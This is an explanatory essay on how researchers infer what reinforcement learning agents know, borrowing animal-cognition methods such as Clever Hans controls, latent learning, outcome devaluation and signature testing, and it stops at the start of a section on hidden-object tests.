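# Cognitive modelling of what reinforcement learning agents know, and the animal-research methods behind it

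## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means for one to know its task

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to behave from rewards, by trial and error, without anyone showing it the right moves. It comes partly from animal psychology. Collins's encyclopedia entry *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to Pavlov's dogs and to the animals that Thorndike and Skinner taught to unlock boxes and play games.

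A system that earns high rewards has not necessarily learned what its designers intended. Psychologists know this problem well from studying animals, since a rat that runs straight to the food may have learned the layout of the maze or only a sequence of movements. Some AI researchers have therefore begun to borrow the tests, controls and models of animal research. Here, cognitive modelling means writing an explicit and usually small mathematical account of how experience affects choices, and checking it against the system's behaviour.

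### A maze with seven squares

Five squares form a corridor running from west to east. The fifth is a junction, with one square to its north and another to its south. One of these two holds the exit and the other is a dead end. A sign in the first square shows which side the exit is on and is visible only from there.

The agent is the system that moves through this maze, and the environment is everything else. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, which here means the agent's square and the side on which the exit lies. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, which here is the walls around its square and, in the first square only, the sign. The second, third and fourth squares look the same. The actions are a step north, south, east or west, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. After each action the agent receives a reward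 of 1 if it has reached the exit and 0 otherwise. A run ends at the exit or at the dead end. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into a probability for each action.

The aim is to collect as much reward as possible, with early reward counting for more than late. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this quantity, the discounted return from time *t*, as

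$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

where *r* is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The fastest run through the maze takes five actions, and only the fifth pays. With γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An agent that wastes two steps on the way gets 0.9⁶, about 0.53. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. For an agent that always turns the right way the junction has a value of 1, and for one that turns at random it has a value of 0.5.

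### How a network learns from reward

In deep RL a neural network with many layers computes the policy. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, start out more or less random. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives the family of training rules known as policy-gradient methods. The agent completes *N* runs, and the training program then shifts the weights θ in the direction

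$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{runs}}\sum_t \big(G_t - V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here π is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and *V* is an estimate of the state's value, often a second output of the same network. The term in brackets is the actual return minus the expected return. Suppose the untrained network gives north and south equal probability at the junction, and *V* is 0.5. A turn that reaches the exit returns 0.5 more than expected, so the program makes that turn a little more probable. A turn into the dead end returns 0.5 less than expected and becomes less probable. Liu and Borisyuk's agents, which searched a simulated pool for a hidden platform, went through three million time steps of this kind of training. Because the rule contains no reference to signs or exits and strengthens whatever happened to precede reward, researchers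 need to investigate what training produced.

A network without memory maps the current observation to an action. If the exit switches sides from run to run, such a network can do no better than chance at the junction, where the sign is out of sight. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it with each new observation. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested recurrent agents in a longer version of this maze, which Bakker introduced in 2002. The first observation is one of two codes that indicate the exit's side, and the rest of the hallway looks the same either way, so the network has to preserve one bit until the junction. Schlegel and colleagues also built a version in which the agent must turn its body to see the walls. In that version, recurrent networks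 with no record of their last action failed to learn, because the same view means different things depending on how the agent came to face it.

### Stored values and predictive models

Model-free learning stores how well things have gone in the past. In the simplest scheme that Collins describes, the agent keeps a value *V* for each option and after every outcome moves it part of the way towards the reward *r*, so that *V* becomes *V* + α(*r* − *V*), where α is the learning rate. Model-based learning stores where each action leads and what is rewarded there, and uses this model of the environment to work out the best choice.

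Model-free and model-based agents behave differently when something changes. Suppose the exit has always been on the north side and the designer moves it south. A model-free agent arrives at the junction with a stored value of 1 for north and 0 for south. With α = 0.5, three unrewarded runs lower the value of north to 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.125, which is still more than 0. The agent keeps turning north until a random exploratory step takes it south, where the reward raises the value of south to 0.5. A model-based agent that has learned of the exit's new place turns south on the next run, because its model has south leading to the south square and that square now has the reward.

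Jensen simulated the contrast by moving the goal of a small grid world after forty episodes. The model-based agent adapted quickly and the agent with stored values did not. However, Jensen gave the model-based agent the updated rewards, so the simulation shows how a model helps once an agent has that information, but not how the agent would get it. Planning also takes more computation at each decision. Collins doubts that the dichotomy describes human and animal learning very well.

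The labels describe how a network is trained, which does not determine what it ends up doing. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used a model-free method to train recurrent networks to forage in large simulated arenas. The agents first explored, then returned by direct routes to food patches they had found earlier, taking into account factors such as how many predators they had met there. The researchers call this planning-like behaviour.

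### Learning with frozen weights

Memory also lets an agent learn without changing its weights. We can cover the sign and keep the exit on one side for ten runs, before a new draw decides the side for the next ten. We feed the network its last action and the reward that followed, and let its hidden state carry over between runs. After enough training on such blocks, we freeze the weights. A good agent may still turn north on its first run, hit the dead end, and then turn south on the other nine. Because the weights are frozen, what it learned about this particular maze can only be in its hidden state.

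Training a network on many related tasks so that it adapts in this way is called meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) demonstrated it in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, using a choice between two levers that give rewards with unknown probabilities. They trained a recurrent network on 20,000 blocks of 100 pulls, with new probabilities for each block, then froze its weights by setting the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new blocks. The best networks lost less reward to bad pulls than two standard algorithms for this problem, though more than the mathematically optimal method. The network performed at chance when its inputs did not include the last reward. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also froze the weights in all their behavioural analyses, so that further training could not explain what the agents did in new arenas.

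An agent in this position has to infer a latent state, a condition that it cannot observe directly. Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence *E* should shift the probability that the exit is north (*N*) and not south (*S*):

$$P(N \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(E \mid N)\,P(N) + P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}$$

Suppose the exit is north in 30% of mazes, and a sign points the right way 80% of the time. When the sign points north, the probability that the exit is north is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. North is now more likely than not, but less likely than the sign's reliability alone would suggest.

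### Three things that "the agent knows" can mean

Someone who says that an agent knows which side the exit is on may mean only that it gets out when the exit's side matters (knowledge as success). They may make the stronger claim that the agent's behaviour changes in the right way when the exit's side changes (knowledge as adjustment). Or they may mean that the network has an internal state that represents the exit's side and drives the turn at the junction (knowledge as inner cause).

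Two agents can get the same score on a task but solve it in different ways. The turn-memoriser trained in a maze whose exit was always north, and its policy is to move east four times and then north. The sign-reader trained in a maze whose exit switched sides. It keeps the sign's direction in its hidden state as it moves east to the junction, then turns that way. When the exit is to the north, both agents get out in five steps on every run, with a return of 0.66. When the exit and the sign are to the south, the turn-memoriser walks into the dead end every time and the sign-reader gets out. The agents also differ internally. If each agent's hidden state is overwritten halfway down the corridor with one from a run in which the sign pointed the other way, the sign-reader turns to the wrong side, while the turn-memoriser still goes north.

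Different internal mechanisms can produce the same adjustment. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the philosopher Martin Davies's distinction between conforming to a rule and having tacit knowledge of it. A system conforms to a rule if its inputs and outputs fit the rule, but it has tacit knowledge only if a common internal cause handles all the cases the rule covers. Suppose the sign comes in ten colours. One network might route all ten through a single "exit north" state, while another has memorised ten separate responses. Testing the networks on those ten colours would not tell them apart, but intervening on their internal states would. Altering the shared state changes the turn for every colour, while altering one memorised link changes it for only one. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), a paper on whether an AI system can hold a belief against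 its own verdict on the evidence, also looks to the role a state plays in the agent's continuing activity and gives little weight to any single output.

Real agents are less clear-cut than these two. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the top right corner region, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" earned about the same reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. In about 5,000 mazes that forced a choice, always predicting "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the distance from the decision point to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice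 depended partly on the layout.

Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network (grids of activity that roughly map the maze) tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a second maze. This changed the most probable move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the second maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent more effectively, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it. The network represents the cheese's position and uses it in choosing moves, but the agent still sometimes goes to the corner instead, so evidence that it "knows where the cheese is" would be a poor basis for predicting that it will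 go there.

### Why reward curves cannot separate them

A reward curve plots average return against training time, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that evaluation in RL still rests mainly on such curves. The average covers only the runs that occur. Two policies that choose alike in every situation that arises produce the same runs with the same probabilities, so their average returns are equal whatever they would do elsewhere. As long as the maze's exit stays north, no agent meets a sign pointing south. An agent that follows the sign and one that always heads north therefore earn the same average return, and training in that maze does not favour reading the sign.

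Averages can also hide differences in behaviour. Liu and Borisyuk sorted their agents' paths into five types, from getting stuck or circling to swimming straight for the platform, and found that a single agent's path type varied between episodes. In one type, the agent tried the corners in turn. If the first corner was the right one, their classifier was likely to label the path as direct navigation, so a lucky guess could look like real navigation even in the full path, which shows more than the score. Simmons-Edler and colleagues restricted some agents' view to what lay ahead of them and found large differences in how those agents searched, despite similar final performance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), which describes agents' behaviour with logical rules, also reports policies that kept changing after the reward curve had levelled off.

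Making a task harder does not necessarily make it easier to tell what an agent knows. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) points out that success in a rich 3D world usually draws on several abilities and allows several strategies, so a high score does not show which ability the agent has.

There is a good argument on the other side, though. Success at one task may say little, but success at enough different tasks implies a great deal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, and that fall short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction δ. They prove that anyone with access to such an agent's policy can compute from it the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error no larger than

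$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent either-or goals and records which half it pursues, since a competent agent pursues the likelier one. For a transition that happens half the time, testing a flawless agent with goals of depth 51 gives the probability to within 0.1. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its policy gives no useful bound. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and acts deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, but the estimate is less accurate for agents that randomise.

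The theorem does not make a reward curve evidence that an agent knows its task, because it does not cover agents that pursue a single goal, as the turn-memoriser and the sign-reader each do. An observer may also be able to compute something from an agent's choices that the network does not use in making them, so the result bears more on knowledge as adjustment than on knowledge as inner cause. The term "world model" blurs this distinction. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use the term for very different things, and even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing such a model.

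### What the detail is good for

Someone who knows which of the two agents is in the maze can say in advance what it will do when the maze changes.

| Change | Turn-memoriser | Sign-reader |
|---|---|---|
| Exit and sign both move south | Dead end | Exit |
| Sign points south, exit stays north | Exit | Dead end |
| Corridor two squares longer, exit north | Steps into a wall before the junction | Exit, if its memory lasts two steps more |
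| Start in the third square, past the sign, exit north | Exit, after two wasted steps | Has nothing to guide its turn |

The turn-memoriser does better in two of the four. Richer knowledge does not always bring a higher score, and a tester who counted only successes might rate the two agents equal. The pattern of successes and failures identifies the agent. The result with the misleading sign also means that the description of the sign-reader needs correcting, because its hidden state stands for what the sign showed and not for the exit itself. Further changes would expose more ambiguities, because any finite set of choices fits more than one inner process, a problem that animal researchers met first.

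### Whether to say "know" at all

Philosophers disagree about whether words like "know" and "believe" apply to reinforcement learning agents. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that there is no generally accepted theory of belief and that ascribing beliefs to AI systems risks anthropomorphism, but that many theories would allow some systems to have beliefs. Dispositionalist theories define belief by its link to behaviour, which is close to knowledge as adjustment. Representationalist theories define it by an inner representation, which is close to knowledge as inner cause.

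The simplest reason to use words like "know" and "think" for machines is convenience. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, gives the example of a phone that "thinks we're in the car park", which misleads nobody. Budding gives a more ambitious reason, which is that tacit knowledge, as Davies defines it, refers to a cause inside the system and so helps predict what an intervention will do.

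Budding also records the main objections. Philosophers have often tied knowledge to justified true belief and to having the concepts involved. A belief can serve many purposes, whereas a state of tacit knowledge usually does one job. The sign-reader fits this objection, since its hidden state determines one turn and nothing else. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, thinks "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that go and look, find something out, and act differently as a result, and that less caution is needed as artificial systems come closer to this, including in virtual worlds. The sign-reader does look and act on what it saw, though in a very small world. Saying that an agent like this "knows" its task does little harm if the writer specifies which claim is meant, because each needs different evidence. A score is enough to support knowledge as success,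 but showing adjustment requires changing the maze, and showing an inner cause requires intervening on the network.

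## How researchers test what an animal knows

Many processes can produce the same behaviour, so watching an animal solve a problem does not reveal how it did so. *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a many-to-one mapping problem, and it applies to machines as much as to animals.

Researchers may credit an animal with an ability it lacks, or miss an ability it has because the test does not suit it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that AI researchers risk making both errors when they give machines tests designed for people. They recommend the methods of comparative cognition, the study of animal minds, which has dealt with both errors for over a century.

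### Clever Hans and unintended cues

In 1904 a horse named Hans drew crowds to a courtyard in Berlin. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to count, add, read and name the day of the week for a given date. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested whether Hans could still answer correctly when nobody present knew the answer.

To test addition, Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each problem after telling each other their numbers. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse got 3 of 31 sums right when the questioners did not know the total and 29 of 31 when they did. With number cards, Hans was right 8% of the time when no person could see the card and 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number. Because Pfungst alternated the two conditions,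 the horse's tiredness or bad temper could not explain the difference.

Pfungst then looked for the cue. He fitted Hans with large blinders, and the horse gave only 2 correct answers in the 35 tests in which it certainly could not see the questioner. When the questioner stepped into view, Hans got 89% right with the blinders still on, so discomfort was not the problem. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly after asking a question and gave a slight upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number, which was when Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Once Pfungst had learned the movements, he could make Hans give any answer he wanted.

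With a weaker control, the horse would have seemed able to answer without seeing the questioner. Von Osten at first allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. If Pfungst had counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, as von Osten did, the horse would have scored above 50% on such tests.

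Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that researchers still submit studies in which the person who knows the right answer also watches the animal choose. One remedy is to have someone who does not know the right answer watch the animal choose. Harlow's apparatus for testing monkeys instead let the experimenter watch the animal without being seen. A simulated maze has no experimenter to give away the answer, but other unintended cues remain, such as the top right corner that Mini and colleagues' cheese-seeking network learned to head for.

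### What rats learn without reward

Hans's behaviour led people to overestimate what it knew, but in the 1920s and 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues found rats that knew more than their behaviour had shown.

In their best-known experiment, published in 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. One group found food at the end every day and steadily made fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days and performed much like the second group, but found food every day from the eleventh. By the twelfth day, these rats were making about as few errors as the first group. They had apparently learned the layout during the ten unrewarded days but had no reason to use it. Tolman called this latent learning.

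Another explanation is that the rats may have found it mildly rewarding when Tolman and Honzik took them out of the maze at the end. The correct turns could then have been gaining strength all along, and food only made the rats keener to perform them. The small improvement in the rats that never found food is consistent with this explanation.

Tolman and Honzik's detour experiment is harder to explain in this way. Three paths of different lengths led to the food, and the short and medium paths shared their last stretch. Rats preferred the short path, then the medium one, then the long one. When the experimenters blocked the short path before the shared stretch, the rats turned back and took the medium path. When the block was in the shared stretch, most of them skipped the medium path and took the long one. A fixed order of preference predicts the medium path in both cases, whereas a rat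 that knows how the paths join should choose as these rats did. However, the maze was a raised track without walls, so the rats may have seen from the choice point that the medium path led to the block.

### Outcome devaluation

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, which psychologists call goal-directed action. Or it may press out of habit, because past rewards have strengthened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it. A habitual press does not depend on the rat expecting or wanting a pellet.

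To tell these apart, researchers make the outcome worthless without letting the animal connect this with the action. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting any food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less, which showed that they had learned what the lever produced. A general loss of appetite could not explain the difference, because the aversions were similarly strong in both groups.

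Many later experiments use two levers. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the standard design:

1. The animal learns to press the left lever for pellets of one flavour and the right lever for pellets of another.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter devalues one flavour, by pairing it with illness or by letting the animal eat its fill.
3. The animal can press either lever, but neither delivers anything.

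Anything that makes the animal less eager overall, such as nausea or finding that the levers have stopped working, should reduce pressing on both levers equally. Only an animal that knows which lever produced which flavour has a reason to prefer one. Akam and colleagues relate these two possible results to two kinds of reinforcement learning agent. Suppose both levers have a stored value of 1 and the experimenter devalues the left lever's flavour. A model-free agent still stores a value of 1 for each lever, so it has no preference. A model-based agent predicts that the left lever will bring food now worth 0, so it presses the right one.

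The test must be run without pellets, a condition called extinction, so that the animal can't learn from them during the test. If a rat that presses out of habit gets a pellet it dislikes, the stored value of pressing falls and the rat soon presses less. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) tested rats both with and without the reward in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Thirsty rats performed two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Immediately afterwards, some received an injection that made them ill, while others received it six hours later. In a test without sugar water, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. When the sugar water came back, they quickly cut down on both. A researcher who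 ran only the test with sugar water would have missed the difference between the actions.

After moderate training, rats usually press a lever less for a devalued food, but after much longer training, called overtraining, they often keep pressing at the same rate even though they would refuse the food if offered it. The standard interpretation is that practice has turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

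Repetition only partly explains why habits form. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reports that rats that can press a lever at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. Bouton's group trained other rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and after more than 1,000 rewarded presses these rats still pressed less when the food lost its value. Only about half of the tones had brought any food, and habits did form when every tone brought some. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. A habit can also weaken when the rat moves to a different box, so the rat seems to keep its knowledge of what the lever produces even after the habit forms.

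Results with two levers are mixed. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites a classic study in which rats trained extensively on two actions for two foods did not form a habit, while *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* describes mice in a similar set-up whose lever pressing did become habitual. Producing habits by overtraining has been hard in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times and failed each time.

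**Why an animal might fail the test.** De Wit and colleagues explain that, to pass, an animal must know that the action leads to the outcome and must judge the outcome by its present needs. An animal could fail because it lacks either one, so failure does not prove that it is acting from habit.

Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which rats drank sugar water, became ill once, and then pressed the lever for it as much as before. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. They may have known what the lever produced, but not yet that they disliked it. Robert Rescorla used two actions and two outcomes, and found that rats changed their choices without this second taste. Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close the action is to the food, since actions just before eating seem to change immediately.

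The same problem affects research on people. In some experiments, participants ate a snack until they were full but kept pressing a key to earn more of it, which looked like habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with money, so that the devalued outcome now cost participants something. Far fewer people appeared to act from habit, and the devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who did. Some had misunderstood the instructions. Experimenters therefore need to check separately that the outcome has lost its value for each subject.

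### When the test hides the ability

Object permanence means acting on the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight. In one common test, the experimenter puts a treat in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows the animal the empty container. An animal that understands what happened should look behind the screen. Dogs often fail, and early researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects.

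Voudouris and colleagues use this case to illustrate how a test can hide an ability. Later research found that the dogs were following the container instead of the treat. In 2014 Corsin Müller and colleagues showed that using a container made dogs do worse even when they could see the treat being moved. This control task kept the distracting container but removed the need to reason about anything hidden. If a dog fails the control task too, its failure in the original test is weak evidence that it lacks object permanence. Studies using other measures now suggest that dogs do have it.

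A dog that just searches near the container could also pass the original test if the experimenter happened to put the empty container down next to the correct screen. The same flaw can therefore make an animal seem to know more or less than it does.

Voudouris and colleagues give a similar example from AI. Language models used to make surprising errors when adding long numbers, which suggested that they had no grasp of arithmetic. Much of the trouble came from how their input was divided, with common groups of digits represented as single symbols. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

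### From success to signatures

All these experiments had to do more than check whether the animal solved the problem. Taylor and colleagues use the term "success testing" for research that relies mainly on that check. Taylor (2015), in *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, argues that a century of success testing has produced plenty of debate and little progress, because an animal that solves a problem need not have solved it as a human would. The alternative is signature testing, in which the researcher looks for limits, errors and biases that one process would produce and other candidate processes would not.

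Bayes' rule shows why errors can be more informative than successes. Written for two rival hypotheses, it is

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Let H₁ be that Tolman's rats know how the paths join, and H₂ that they have a fixed order of preference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rat has a 95% chance of reaching the food under either hypothesis when nothing is blocked. Its success then leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged, however many times the test is repeated. With the block in the shared stretch, suppose the probability of taking the long path is 0.8 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂. A single rat that takes the long path now multiplies the odds of H₁ over H₂ by eight. In any test, a result distinguishes between two explanations only to the extent that its probability differs between them.

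Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Kea show three signatures of domain-general statistical inference*, applied the approach to kea, a New Zealand parrot. An experimenter took tokens from two jars, and the birds had to predict which sample was more likely to contain the kind of token that earned a reward. Choosing the jar with more rewarding tokens would work on many such problems, but it would fail if one jar had 20 rewarding tokens out of 25 and the other had 40 out of 200, because the first jar is the better bet. The kea chose by proportion. They also took account of a barrier that put some of a jar's tokens out of reach, and of an experimenter's bias towards one kind of token. A simple rule might explain any one of these results, but it is harder to find one that explains all three.

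Even this careful design may have allowed an unintended cue. In an addendum published three months later, Bastos and Taylor reported that some tokens may have been visible between the experimenter's fingers. They found 10 possible cases in the 432 trials they could check frame by frame on video.

To use a signature test, the researcher has to know what errors each process would produce, and a rival process that nobody has thought of may produce the same ones. Errors can also come from the senses or the body. For example, a bird and a human might reason alike but make different mistakes because they see differently. Researchers also cannot assume that several tests named after one ability measure the same thing. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on bird cognition, describes a study that gave 200 young pheasants three foraging problems. The birds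 that did well on one did not reliably do well on the others, which suggested that motivation mattered more than ability.

### Morgan's canon

When the evidence fits both a rich explanation and a simple one, many researchers choose the simple one. They are following Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. It forbids explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

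Morgan's dog shows why the rule is attractive. The terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by putting its head under the latch and lifting. Morgan had watched it learn, and knew that it had pushed its head between the railings in many places before it found the right one by chance. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

Critics have raised several objections:

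- There is no agreed scale of higher and lower faculties. It is not obvious, for example, whether remembering hundreds of separate responses is lower than learning one general rule.
- The simplest process does not always give the simplest explanation. A single rich ability may account for twenty experiments that would otherwise need twenty separate associations, each invented to fit one result.
- The canon guards against only one of the two errors. Anyone who applied it to the early dog experiments would have settled on the wrong answer.
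- For closely related species, the primatologist Frans de Waal argues, similar behaviour is more likely to come from similar processes, so assuming a difference between humans and apes also needs evidence.

Morgan later added that the canon allows explanations that appeal to a higher process if there is independent evidence that the species has it. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick would drop the canon and have researchers accept whichever explanation the evidence favours, or suspend judgement if it favours neither. His standard seems right for deciding what to believe, but the canon is still useful for planning experiments, because researchers who follow it have to name the simplest rival explanation and design a test that it would fail.

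### How much associative learning can explain

The usual simple alternative to a cognitive explanation is associative learning, in which an animal forms links between stimuli, responses and rewards. Researchers often reject it after ruling out only its most basic form. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) tested a somewhat stronger form by simulating two experiments that researchers had taken as evidence of planning.

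In a 2006 study, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call let orangutans and bonobos choose among four objects, one of which was a tool they had learned to use to get a reward. The apes then left the room for an hour or more, and could use the tool when they returned if they had chosen it. In a 2017 study, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens a similar choice, with a delay of 15 minutes or 17 hours. The useful object was either a stone that worked an apparatus or a bottle cap that the birds could trade for food. In some tests, the ravens could instead take a small treat immediately. Both the apes and the ravens chose the useful object more often than chance would predict, and the ravens usually passed up the treat.

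Lind's simulated animal has two kinds of memory. One holds *v*, the value of doing behaviour *B* when it perceives stimulus *S*. The other holds *w*, the value of the stimulus itself. After the animal does *B* and meets the next stimulus *S′*, both change:

$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B}), \qquad \Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Here *u* is the inborn value of the next stimulus, which is high for food and zero for a tool, and α is the learning rate. The animal chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to $e^{v}$. Because *w* appears in both equations, a stimulus that comes before food becomes rewarding in itself, as a clicker does for a trained dog. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

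Lind set α to 0.2, the main reward to 6, the small treat to 2 and every initial *v* to 1. This example also assumes that every *w* starts at 0, and it leaves out the small penalty that Lind attached to each action. The first time the animal uses the tool and gets the reward, the value of using it rises from 1 to 2, and the apparatus gains a value of 1.2. The next time the animal picks up the tool and comes to the apparatus, the value of picking up the tool rises from 1 to 1.04. With enough repetition, that value approaches 6. An animal choosing between the tool at 6 and the treat at 2 would then take the tool 98% of the time, although it has no concept of the future.

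The simulation fails without the stimulus values. Picking up the tool is never followed directly by food, so the value of picking it up falls from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, and the simulated animal increasingly takes the treat. A researcher who had tested only this basic version would have wrongly ruled out associative learning.

The full version reproduced the main results, including the ravens' higher success rate, which Lind attributes to their longer training and their experience of the useless objects. But the real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones. In one control, apes received food for bringing the tool back without using it. They brought it in only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than in the simulation. Mulcahy and Call took this poor performance as evidence that the apes had been planning in the other tests. Lind replies that the link between tool and food was less clear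 in this control, so it would also have been harder to learn by association.

Lind's learner responds only to what it currently perceives, so it could not solve the seven-square maze, where the sign is out of sight at the junction. It would need a memory trace, a record of the sign that lasts until the junction, so that "junction after a north sign" and "junction after a south sign" can have different values. Lind and Vera Vinken later tested a similar learner on a wider range of tasks from animal research, some of which required an added memory trace. Lind's 2018 simulations leave out birds that store food, such as scrub jays, whose hunger and storing habits the model does not represent.

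These simulations weaken the case that the apes and ravens were planning, but they do not show that the animals learned by association. Lind's learner also would not reproduce the results of the other experiments described here. In a two-lever devaluation test, it would change the value of pressing a lever only after a press led to a new result. Making one food unpleasant somewhere else would leave both levers' values unchanged, so the learner would have no preference, whereas moderately trained rats do. It would also do badly in Tolman and Honzik's maze, because value moves back only one choice point per run, so the first rewarded run would improve only the last of the fourteen turns. Lind acknowledges that such models cannot simulate different outcomes or reorganise what they have learned, and recommends testing animals without rewards, as devaluation studies do. In the ape and raven studies,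 correct choices still earned rewards during most of the tests, so the animals could keep learning.

### Testing a network with frozen weights

Suppose we train a network in a simulated room where the left lever gives red pellets and the right lever gives blue ones, each worth a reward of 1. We then freeze its weights, change the program so that red pellets are worth 0, and let it choose between the levers without giving it any pellets. It will choose as it would have without the change, because its action probabilities depend only on its weights and what it has observed, and we changed neither. We therefore can't use this test to find out whether the network knows which lever gives which pellet.

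Unlike a network, a rat has a body that food affects, so it can feel full or ill. Even so, some of the rats that Balleine and colleagues describe had to taste the sugar water again before their pressing changed. With a network, the experimenter has to provide a means of learning that an outcome's value has changed, and there are three main ways to do this.

**Experience in memory.** If the network is recurrent and receives its rewards as input, we can put it in a room with red pellets and no levers, and give it a reward of −1 each time it eats a pellet. We then return it to the levers without resetting its hidden state. If it now prefers the blue lever, it has combined what it learned about red pellets with what it knew about the levers. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret. When pellets never change value during training, the network isn't rewarded for keeping track of their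 value, so it may ignore the new information even if it knows what each lever does.

Experimenters can train the network with an extra input that shows what each colour is currently worth, much as hunger does for an animal. This makes the test easy to run, but the network might just learn which lever to press for each setting of the input, which would be a habit triggered by the input. To guard against this, they can hold back some combinations of values during training and use them only in the test.

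**Further training.** We can unfreeze the weights, train the network on red pellets alone until it avoids them, and freeze it again for the test. But changing the weights for one situation can alter behaviour in others for reasons unrelated to what the network knows about the levers. To control for this, we can adapt Adams and Dickinson's use of a control group. We make two copies of the network, devalue red pellets for one and blue pellets for the other, and see whether each copy turns away from the lever that gave its own devalued pellet.

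The test should still take place without pellets, because even with frozen weights, a recurrent network could otherwise learn from the results of its presses, as a rat can. The experimenter can save the network's hidden state before the test and restore it afterwards, so the same agent can take many versions of the test, each as if it were the first. This is impossible with a rat, because its experience of a test cannot be undone.

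## Animal tests given to artificial agents: the case of hidden objects

Researchers can rebuild an animal experiment with virtual walls, ramps and food, and let an artificial agent move around in it using a simulated camera. Tests with hidden objects are a good example because one study gave similar tests to trained agents, children, and a simple program that could not remember anything.

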